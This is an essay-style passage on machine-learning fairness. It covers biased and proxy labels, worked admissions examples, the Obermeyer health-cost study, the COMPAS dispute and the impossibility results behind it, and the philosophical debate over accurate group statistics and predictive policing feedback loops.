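### Finding requirements for learned systems

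Amazon seems to have discovered that it required gender-neutral ratings by building a tool that didn't produce them. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) propose a framework called REAL for making such discoveries systematically. Developers use failures to explore alternative requirements, then refine them step by step and record how each one changed. The framework treats requirements for the data, the model and the whole system together. They demonstrate it on autonomous driving, where a failure is usually easier to recognize than an unfair rejection.

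*Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify requirements before anything fails. Developers use what they already know to model what causes what, then derive detailed requirements for the data and the learned model. In an admissions system, they might record that ability affects exam results, and that a surname affects a prejudiced assessor's grade but not ability. The grade would then be an unsuitable label unless someone removed the surname's influence. Recording this knowledge also lets reviewers see and challenge it.

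Both proposals qualify Kästner's claim that learned models have no specification. Although developers can't specify every output, they can specify more than a set of examples and a target accuracy.

Another reason to set requirements for the whole system is that fixing one learned model can make the system less correct, which should never happen when fixing a component of ordinary software. Kästner, Kang and Apel describe an image-captioning system, made of three learned models, that captioned a photograph "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", though there was no computer in it. When researchers gave the system a perfect list of the objects in the photograph, the new caption included a person who wasn't there. A college that corrects its scoring model should therefore check the final admissions decisions too, since a later step may have depended on the old scores.

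### What "unfit" adds to "incorrect"

Critics of the faithful model might say that "unfit" is a politer word for "incorrect". If correctness includes meeting users' needs, as it does in one of the IEEE's definitions, then the St George's admissions system was both unfit and incorrect, and the choice of word matters little.

But calling a model "unfit" always raises the question of what it is unfit for, which prevents some pointless arguments. The historian and the admissions office, for instance, no longer have to explain how one model can be both correct and incorrect. Fitness also comes in degrees, which suits models that everyone expects to make some mistakes.

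Fitness is a judgment about a model's overall usefulness, but a rejected applicant wants to know whether her own rejection was wrong. Hearing that developers expect occasional errors would be little comfort to her. A supplier can also use the word "fitness" to avoid responsibility, by saying that the model is fine and the customer chose the wrong use for it. "Incorrect" suits these complaints better when someone can point to a definite rule that the system broke, such as the rule against changing a score because of sex.

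### The buyer's purpose and the applicants' interests

A tool can be fit for the buyer's purpose and still treat applicants unfairly. Suppose Amazon's tool had worked as its makers hoped. Of 100 applicants, 15 men and five women are excellent, and the tool always returns five of the excellent men. Every recommendation is good, so the buyer has what it wanted. A fair choice among the 20 would give each a 25% chance. With this tool, each excellent man has a 33% chance and each excellent woman has no chance.

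The buyer would notice a problem only if talent were scarce. If just three men and two women were excellent, a buyer whose tool excluded women would have to fill two of the five places with weaker men. Competition for good staff therefore gives employers some reason to care about discrimination, but that reason is weakest when they have plenty of good applicants.

Kästner's account can accommodate the women's complaint because he says a requirements engineer must identify legal constraints. But he also says a specification should fit the needs of most users or of the important ones, and rejected applicants are not ordinarily considered users of a hiring tool. Coston and colleagues address this more directly by making value-alignment a separate condition and including affected communities among those whose values matter. By their standard, the imaginary tool could be valid and reliable but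 still unjustified.

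## Is the historical record true?

Employers usually train hiring tools on their own past decisions. If those decisions were right, a model that matches them will mostly be right too, though people may object to an accurate prediction for other reasons. If some decisions were wrong, the harm depends on how many were wrong and which applicants the errors affect.

A label can be false, as when a prejudiced panel marks a qualified applicant as a reject. It can also accurately record the wrong thing, as when a model meant to predict crime learns from arrests. Researchers call this second kind of label a proxy, because it stands in for something nobody recorded.

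### People, measurements and decisions

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish three things that people often confuse. The construct space contains people as they really are in the respects that matter for a decision. The observed space contains what someone has measured about them. The decision space contains the possible outcomes, such as admission and rejection. A college might care about grit, for example, but it can't observe grit directly, so it has to use a questionnaire score. Friedler and colleagues mostly discuss applicants' features, but labels are observations too. At St George's, an applicant's promise as a doctor belonged to the construct space, and the panel's grading belonged to the observed space.

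Each space has a distance between people, which represents how different they are for the purpose at hand. Distortion measures how badly an observation changes these distances:

distortion = the largest gap, for any two people, between their true distance and their observed distance

Collier had an administrator change the sex and race on a file. Both versions had the same true score, but the program scored them 18 points apart. If the panel graded the same way, its distortion was at least 18 points.

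Random errors distort comparisons within a group as much as comparisons between groups. Friedler and colleagues define structural bias as a greater distortion between groups than within them. If a test scores everyone in one group ten points too low, it still ranks the members of that group correctly, but every comparison with someone outside the group is wrong by ten points.

Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone who wants a fair decision has to assume something about it. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the distortion is close to zero. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups are nearly identical in the construct space. Some people hold the second assumption as a factual belief. Others think the groups do differ, but only because of circumstances such as bad schools, and that the decision should ignore those differences.

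The remedy depends on which assumption is chosen. If the data are accurate, treating people with similar data similarly is fair, though a yes-or-no decision must still treat some nearly identical people differently at the cutoff. If the groups are equal in the traits the decision is meant to depend on, a system that gives them similar results does not discriminate. But if the groups differ in those traits, equalizing their results is unfair to the group that performs better.

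The two assumptions can both be true, if the groups are equal and the data are accurate, or both be false, if the groups differ a little and the data exaggerate the difference. In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) criticize machine-learning researchers for treating historical data as accurate and neutral, which amounts to making the first assumption without defending it.

### What a model learns from a prejudiced panel

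Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified. The panel accepted all of the qualified As, 40% of the qualified Bs and no one unqualified, so it accepted 500 As and 200 Bs. The applicants' files show who is qualified, but nothing in them distinguishes the qualified Bs the panel accepted from those it rejected.

A model that accepts the qualified As and rejects all the Bs differs from the panel's decisions on 200 of the 2,000 applicants, so it is 90% accurate against the record. But it rejects 500 qualified people, so it is only 75% accurate against the truth. A model that accepts everyone qualified differs from the panel's decisions on 300 applicants, so it is 85% accurate against the record and 100% accurate against the truth. Training that minimizes error on the record will therefore produce the model that rejects every B, even though the panel accepted 200 of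 them, because any given qualified B is more likely to be labeled "reject" than "accept."

Now suppose the panel rejected only 40% of the qualified Bs. The ranking of the two models is reversed:

| Model | Accuracy against the record if the panel rejected 60% of qualified Bs | Accuracy against the record if it rejected 40% | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts qualified As, rejects all Bs | 90% | 85% | 75% |
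| Accepts everyone qualified | 85% | 90% | 100% |

With the less prejudiced panel, the best yes-or-no classifier makes no mistakes and copies none of the panel's bias, because "accept" is now the more likely label for a qualified B.

The model's scores still copy the bias. If the model estimates each applicant's chance of acceptance, it will give qualified As 100% and equally qualified Bs 60%. This does no harm if the college accepts everyone who scores above 50%. But if the college has 500 places and gives them to the highest scorers, every place goes to an A. With 700 places, Bs would get 200, whereas a random choice among the qualified would give them about 350.

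Real files seldom show clearly who is qualified, so a milder prejudice can be enough to change the classifier's decisions. Suppose 60% of the Bs with a certain kind of file are qualified, and the panel rejects one in five of the qualified ones along with all the unqualified ones. It then accepts 48% of the Bs with that kind of file. Because this is less than half, the most accurate predictor of the panel's decisions rejects all of them.

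This may help explain the results of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), in which researchers relabeled some of a disadvantaged group's positive examples as negative. Even a 20% relabeling rate could noticeably harm fairness, and label bias did considerably more damage than removing members of the group from the data. The main effect was on the group's true positive rate. A company that responds to complaints by collecting more examples from an underrepresented group may therefore be fixing the smaller problem.

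### When a fairness constraint can recover the truth

Fairness constraints have a reputation for reducing accuracy. They can't improve accuracy on the training labels, because they rule out some of the models the computer could otherwise have chosen. But if the labels are biased, the models they rule out may be ones that match the labels and get the facts wrong.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a model trained only on biased labels can still learn the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels if it is constrained to satisfy equal opportunity. Equal opportunity requires a model to have the same true positive rate in both groups. The builder has only the recorded labels, so in practice, among the people the panel accepted, the model must accept the same share of As as of Bs.

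In the example with the more prejudiced panel, the model that rejects every B breaks this rule, because it accepts all of the As the panel accepted and none of the Bs. The correct model, which accepts everyone qualified, satisfies the rule because it accepts everyone the panel accepted in both groups. Models that reject everybody or accept everybody also satisfy it, but their accuracy against the record is only 65% and 35%, respectively. The correct model's accuracy is 85%, the highest the rule allows.

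The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The data for group A are accurate.
- The best classifier accepts the same share of each group. It also has the same error rate, η, in each, and its errors are random. (Some errors are unavoidable because features never settle everything.)
- Group B's data may be missing some examples. The shares of its positive and negative examples that remain are β₊ and β₋, and what is missing is random within each of these classes.
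- The panel has mislabeled a share ν of B's remaining positive examples as negative, again at random.
- There is unlimited data, and the model can use or infer each person's group.

If r is B's share of the population, the best true classifier has the lowest error on the biased data, out of all those that satisfy equal opportunity, when both of these hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

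(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The two conditions mean that the right classifier fits the record better than rejecting everybody and accepting everybody, respectively. In the example, r = 0.5, η = 0, ν = 0.6 and no examples are missing, so the expressions equal 0.4 and 1. The right classifier accepts half the applicants and rejects half, so its accuracy on the record is higher than that of the two extreme models by half these values, or 20 and 50 percentage points, which matches the accuracies above.

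The constraint works because the panel treated the As properly, so a model that rejects the Bs must also reject As and lose accuracy. If Bs made up 90% of applicants, the first expression would be −0.08. Rejecting everybody would then match the record 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the right classifier.

Other fairness constraints are less reliable. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so the model must accept equal shares of the As and Bs whom the panel rejected. The correct model accepts none of the 500 rejected As but 300 of the 800 rejected Bs (37.5%), so equalized odds would rule it out. Demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates, would allow the correct model here because half of each group is qualified. But if half of the qualified Bs were missing from the data, only a third of the remaining Bs would be qualified, and demographic parity would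 rule out the correct model too.

The theorem is a good answer to the claim that making a model fairer must make it less accurate. It is much weaker as a practical remedy, because prejudice often does not affect the members of a group at random. Suppose the 300 qualified Bs whom the panel rejected had all attended the same college. A model could learn to reject exactly those people. It would match the record perfectly and satisfy equal opportunity, because it would accept every B the panel accepted, but it would still unfairly reject those 300 people.

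The assumption that the groups are equal also matters once η is above zero. If the best classifier is wrong about 10% of each group and accepts half of the As but only a fifth of the Bs, it finds 90% of the qualified As and 69% of the qualified Bs, which equal opportunity would forbid. The theorem therefore depends on something close to "we're all equal". Blum and Stangl admit that this won't be realistic everywhere, but they point to evidence that some crimes are about equally common in groups with very different arrest rates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and other sets of candidate models, but still requires the classifier that is best on the true data to be fair.

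A simulation of bank lending in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) was less encouraging. As the recorded repayments became a more biased measure of true repayments, the model's true accuracy fell steadily. Most methods of correcting the finished model's outputs failed to make it fair by any of the group measures. The exceptions were leaving sex out of the inputs and forcing equal approval rates, and neither of these uses the labels to define what is fair. (Leaving sex out would presumably help less if the other inputs revealed it.)

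*ProbLog4Fairness* lets developers specify how they think bias entered the data, with separate templates for biased labels and biased features. When tested on unbiased data, models trained this way came close to the best achievable performance, even as bias in the training data increased. But developers still have to correctly identify how the bias entered the data.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

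Labels can be wrong about one group even when nobody who assigned them was prejudiced. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) mentions research on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. The profiles therefore exaggerate the height difference between the sexes. Jacobs and Wallach also describe a British benefits system that totaled claimants' wages over rolling one-month periods. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits, even though both payments were recorded correctly.

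Some researchers recommend borrowing a habit from the social sciences, distinguishing what is being measured from how it is measured. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess defendants, is presented as measuring the risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that police never discover and includes false arrests.

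The best-known case of a bad proxy comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that helps American health systems choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses. The program used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict how much their care would cost the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

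The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their later costs and health. The program was well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia at the same score.

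Health systems spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and doctors' own biases. Because of this gap, a program that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the patients selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label:

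| Label used in training | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions found in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive and sick patients, so an overall accuracy test would not have revealed how much their results differed for Black patients. Doctors didn't correct the problem either. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

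The program's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, and its predictions of those needs were biased. It could still be defended on the grounds that it predicted cost equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues agree that cost was a reasonable choice of label, because the support is partly meant to save money. The recorded costs were accurate and were misleading only when used as a measure of illness.

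The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If so, the program's bias is probably larger than the study found. The laboratory results indicate bias in the same direction as the diagnoses do.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company to replace the cost label with one that combined cost and health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without a new learning method. This supports the view that the original program was faulty because of its choice of label.

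When a model is trained on a bad proxy, giving it more features can also make it worse at predicting the true outcome, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. If two people have identical criminal records but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of them, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests will raise that person's score because of the neighborhood, when it should lower the score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise leaving out any feature that, after accounting for the other features, is related to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the opposite direction.

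### How to find errors without knowing the truth

A fair panel and a prejudiced one can leave identical records, so evidence of bias has to come from somewhere else. Such evidence does not require knowing who was truly qualified.

Sometimes measurements are so inconsistent that they can't all be right. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teaching quality gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much in a year. But consistent measurements can still be wrong, as the scores from a panel that always penalized women would be.

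Comparing a label with similar labels is risky for the same reason. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that rely on arrests, and this agreement would give false reassurance. The health program had passed a check of this kind, in which the Society of Actuaries judged it and nine other widely used programs by how well they predicted cost.

A college that still has its panel can run a correspondence experiment by sending the panel matched applications under different names. But this tests only the current panel, and the people who made the old decisions may have retired.

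The college could instead ask independent assessors to regrade old files, with names and other signs of group membership removed, but it has to choose the files carefully. In the two-group example, if it sent only the files of people the panel had accepted, the assessors would find 700 qualified applicants and no mistakes, because the 300 mistakes are all among the rejected Bs. A random sample of 100 rejected Bs would contain about 37 qualified people, while a sample of rejected As would contain none. *proxymate* (2026), a framework for checking proxies, similarly warns that a model can look accurate on a sample with known answers and still give biased results for the whole population if the sample isn't representative.

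Later outcomes have the same gap, since a college never finds out how its rejected applicants would have done. It could admit a few of them at random. If it admitted 40 of the rejected Bs in the example, about 15 should do well, which would be hard to explain if the panel had been fair. This is expensive, and unkind to students who then fail. Outcomes may also reflect how the college treats its students, not just how able they are. Obermeyer and colleagues' task was easier because they had health data on patients whether or not the program selected them.

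In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes a test for cases where the true outcome is unavailable. The tester names acceptable substitutes for the target and something the model should not be predicting, such as race. The model passes if there is strong evidence that its scores predict the substitutes better. Coston tried this on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The substitutes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which it predicted better than any of the three substitutes for 91% of the students.

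That result is less damning than it looks, because 93% of the students were white. The test converts the model's scores into probabilities for each outcome, so even a useless model that gave everyone the same score would predict "white" with 93% confidence and usually be right. The same model would do no better than chance at predicting whose grades would be above the median. The law school model's rankings are a better reason for concern. It scores a random white student above a random non-white student 89% of the time, but it scores a student with above-median first-year grades above one without them only 63% of the time.

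Coston stresses that failing the test is inconclusive, and that passing it does not show that the substitutes are good. A tool could predict arrests better than it predicts race even if arrests were a poor record of crime.

When several labels are available, choosing among them may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisited the health-cost problem using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. It reports that its method could identify the least biased of three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. But someone has to think of a better label and record it before the method can choose it.

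Software engineers have also tried to find bad labels automatically. Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairway* that earlier methods for reducing bias trusted the original labels, and they instead search the training data for biased examples. Their method adapts the kind of swap test that Collier used. They report that the resulting models are fairer and perform almost as well, though they test the models against labels from the same datasets. One of the datasets records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and its label for a woman with a low salary is accurate even if the salary is unjust.

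A record can also be true at first and misleading later. Green and Hu imagine reforms that reduce reoffending in communities of color. A model trained on older data would still predict the old rates, and judges who relied on it might give defendants longer sentences than their actual risk warranted. Recent outcomes would reveal this error if courts still released enough people to detect it.

These methods are better at showing that a record is biased than at showing what it should have contained. Collier's test, for example, did not identify the people a fair panel would have interviewed.

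## Can an accurate prediction still be a wrong output?

A true record can also reflect injustice, so correcting a false one would not end the dispute. Suppose every label is correct, and one group does reoffend or default on loans more often because past discrimination left its members with worse schools, jobs and housing. A model that predicts this difference is accurate, but people who accept all of this still disagree about whether its outputs are right.

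### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known disagreement of this kind began in May 2016, when the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, the risk tool that American courts use. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people as higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28.0% of Black people and 47.7% of white people as low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

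Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, "unequivocally" rejected this conclusion in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. (Equivant now sells Northpointe's products.) The company appealed to predictive parity, which requires a higher-risk rating to be right equally often for each group. COMPAS nearly met this standard, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants it rated higher-risk later reoffended. Larson and colleagues had also reported these figures.

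ProPublica and Northpointe used the same data. ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had received a higher-risk rating, while Northpointe counted how many of the people with a higher-risk rating reoffended. A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about ProPublica's number, and a judge reading a score has good reason to care about Northpointe's.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the dataset raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It inflated Northpointe's figures for how often higher-risk ratings were right, but had little effect on the error rates that ProPublica emphasized. The data also counted a new arrest as reoffending, and arrests are a poor record of crime. But the two standards would conflict even if every label were correct.

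### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the conflict to base rates. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The argument uses four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as higher-risk who reoffend.
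- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

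FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2. In a group with a base rate of 50%, the tool flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders. Since only 80% of its flags are right, it also flags 100 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. In a group with a base rate of 20%, it flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and 40 of the 800 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 5%.

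A designer can equalize the false positive rates only by making something else unequal. In each cell below, the figure for the group with the 50% base rate comes first.

| What the designer equalizes | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% | 20% and 5% |
| PPV and FPR | 80% and 80% | 80% and 20% | 5% and 5% |
| FNR and FPR | 80% and 50% | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% |

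Equalizing the positive predictive value and false positive rate in this way means missing 80% of the reoffenders in one group. Equalizing the false positive and false negative rates instead means that flagged people in one group have an 80% chance of reoffending, while those in the other have a 50% chance.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much of ProPublica's gap came from base rates. If COMPAS's PPV had been 0.61 and its FNR 0.36 for both races, base rates of 51% and 39% would have produced false positive rates of about 43% and 26%, a gap of 16 points compared with the 21 that ProPublica found.

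*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. It considers three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-reoffenders. A tool can meet all three only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or it predicts perfectly.

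A short calculation shows why. Let a be the average score of reoffenders and b the average score of everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

which means that b = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a). If a and b are the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both only if a = 1 and b = 0. The tool would then give every reoffender a score of 100% and everyone else a score of 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The results apply to human judges as much as to software.

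When base rates differ between groups, no realistic system can meet a requirement for both calibration and equal error rates. If a model is faulty whenever it fails its requirements, this requirement would make every realistic model faulty, and the word "faulty" would no longer help anyone choose between them. The people who write the requirements have to decide which conditions matter most for the intended use. They may also be able to relax a condition without abandoning it. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker condition, related to calibration, that is compatible with equal error rates in realistic cases.

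One way to choose is to look at what happens to people after they get a score. Chouldechova analyzes a simple policy that gives a short sentence to people with low scores and a long one to people with high scores. If the sentences were 12 and 24 months, then with ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend an average of about 2.6 more months in prison than white defendants (12 × (0.449 − 0.235)). If a high score led to an offer of help instead, the same errors would give a larger share of these Black defendants help they didn't need.

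The COMPAS dispute weakens the claim that accuracy is enough to make a tool correct, because a tool can be about equally reliable for two groups by one measure and still have very different error rates for them. It also weakens the opposing claim that unequal error rates prove a tool faulty, because some inequality is unavoidable when the groups' base rates differ, even if the tool uses its information perfectly.

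### Hedden's coins

The proofs create a dilemma only if fairness requires all the conditions. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden examines eleven statistical criteria and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups.

Hedden imagines people who each receive a random coin and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Every coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. The algorithm ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. It is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

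Room A has 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their chances, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But an algorithm that predicts heads for the 75% and 60% coins has a false positive rate of 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and false negative rates of 10% and 40%. Its predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% of the time in room B. The algorithm violates all the criteria except calibration, only because room B has more borderline cases.

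Hedden accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness, for example if it leads someone to discover that an algorithm uses race. But he separates a fair prediction from a fair decision. If a city's congestion charge hurts poor drivers, the city can keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Mayson relies on the same distinction when she proposes keeping accurate risk scores but responding to them differently.

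One reply, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use, and that some of the criteria he rejects might be necessary for those systems. A coin's chance of landing heads is a property of that coin, whereas a defendant's score depends on how other people with similar records behaved and on someone's choice of which similarities to count. Hedden also admits that his rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and don't affect anyone's coin. One example is enough to show that fairness does not always require equal error rates, but it doesn't show that courts should ignore error rates, because nobody can establish in advance that COMPAS is as fair as the coin algorithm.

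*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, so they shouldn't think it makes algorithms unfairly biased. The result of a calibration test also depends on which groups the tester checks. Chouldechova mentions early findings that a federal risk tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, was calibrated by race but not by gender. Suppose 100 people of one race each have a score of 60%, and 40 of the 50 men and 20 of the 50 women reoffend. The score is right for the group as a whole, but it overstates the women's rate by 20 points.

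In a further variation from Hedden, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and each coin in room B has a 30% chance. The only way to give calibrated scores is to use the room. If this makes calibration conflict with a rule against considering group membership, Hedden is inclined to give up the rule. Giving it up seems harmless for rooms, but if the groups were races, it would mean giving people different scores because of their race.

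### Accurate generalizations about groups

Philosophers disagree about whether it can be wrong to draw a conclusion about someone from a true statistic about their group. Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, describes a social club with about 500 guests, five of whom are Black, and 50 staff, all of whom are Black. The male guests and staff all wear tuxedos. Agnes, a member, sees a Black man standing near the coat check and concludes that he works there. Because 50 of the 55 Black people at the club are staff, the chance that she is right is about 91%. People readily believe that it will rain when the forecast gives a 90% chance, yet Basu regards Agnes's belief as a clear case of racism.

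According to moral encroachment, the moral stakes can affect how much evidence a person needs to be justified in believing something. On a simple version of this view, evidence justifies a belief if

probability of the belief, given the evidence ≥ t

where the threshold t rises when a belief risks wronging somebody. Practical stakes may work in a similar way. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish has no nuts, that may be good enough for a diner who merely dislikes nuts but not for one who could die from eating them.

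Applied to a model, this version of the view locates the mistake in turning 91% into the flat classification "staff", not in the figure itself. A developer who sets a cutoff for classifying people takes that step for everyone who uses the system, so the classifications could be unjustified even if the probabilities are correct. Basu thinks something is wrong with Agnes's reasoning however strong the statistic is. If that is right, raising the cutoff would not be enough, and Agnes would need a different kind of evidence, such as the man's answer when she asks whether he works there.

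Evidentialists hold that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* defends this position and argues that it can still account for what is morally wrong in such cases. The real incident behind Basu's example supports Gardiner's argument. A woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed her coat check to the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a party there. He pointed out that all the attendants were in uniform. She had overlooked better evidence, so her belief that he was an attendant was unjustified even by evidential standards alone.

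Basu's version removes the uniforms, so an evidentialist needs another answer. One is that Agnes is allowed to believe the man is probably staff, but it would be unethical to treat him as staff without checking. Basu replies that beliefs can themselves be insulting. The belief that women are bad drivers is still insulting if the person who holds it promises never to treat women differently. Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*, defends evidentialism on moral grounds, arguing that people usually have a moral duty to base their beliefs on evidence alone.

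The evidentialist answer is easier to apply to a model than to a person, because a model has no private opinions that could insult anyone. Only the output that people see or act on matters. An output that automatically rejects an applicant is an action as well as a prediction, and both sides can agree that accuracy alone doesn't justify it.

Jessie Munton, a philosopher at Cambridge, gives a different explanation that does not require morality to affect the standards of evidence. *Beyond accuracy* (Munton, 2019) distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, which is how far one can legitimately extend it to new cases. *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, an article accompanying a Hear This Idea podcast interview, illustrates the distinction with dogs. A high proportion of Dalmatians in Britain are infertile because their owners have them spayed. Someone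 who advises a friend not to bother spaying a Dalmatian, because the breed is infertile anyway, has an accurate statistic but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

An accurate prediction can still mislead a model's users. Suppose a model correctly predicts that students from a neglected school have a 40% chance of finishing a degree with the college's present level of support. To decide whom to help, the college needs to know how many would finish *with extra tutoring*, which the figure doesn't show. Munton (2023) argues in *Lost in (Modal) Space* that believing in proportion to the evidence can help people learn how the world is while making it harder to learn how it could be.

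Munton's distinction explains how a model can be accurate about a group's disadvantage and still give bad advice about how to reduce it. But it doesn't explain every objectionable use of a statistic. Agnes's 91% applies to the club that evening, so if she is wrong to rely on it, it must be for another reason.

The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", but Google translated "O bir doktor" as "He is a doctor" and "O bir hemşire" as "She is a nurse". Cao (2018) calls this statistically accurate, because doctors are more likely to be men and nurses women, but asks when it is appropriate to rely on such facts. Even if the guess about the doctor's sex is usually right, the translation is wrong because it adds information that the Turkish sentence doesn't contain.

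### Predictions that change what they predict

The predictions discussed so far did not change the outcomes they predicted, but people often act on a prediction and so affect whether it comes true. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. The algorithm's harms can therefore be assessed only in the organization that uses it.

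In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sells crime-prediction software to police, on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes to predict where crime will occur the next day. Lum and Isaac compared its predictions with estimates of drug use from a national health survey, which suggested that use was fairly even across the city and roughly equal between races. But a few poor and largely non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

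The algorithm repeatedly picked the areas that police already focused on, and it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. Lum and Isaac then simulated what would happen if officers discovered 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and those crimes were added to its data. The algorithm's estimates of where most crime occurred increasingly favored the places it had already chosen. Lum and Isaac concluded that the algorithm was "predicting future policing, not future crime".

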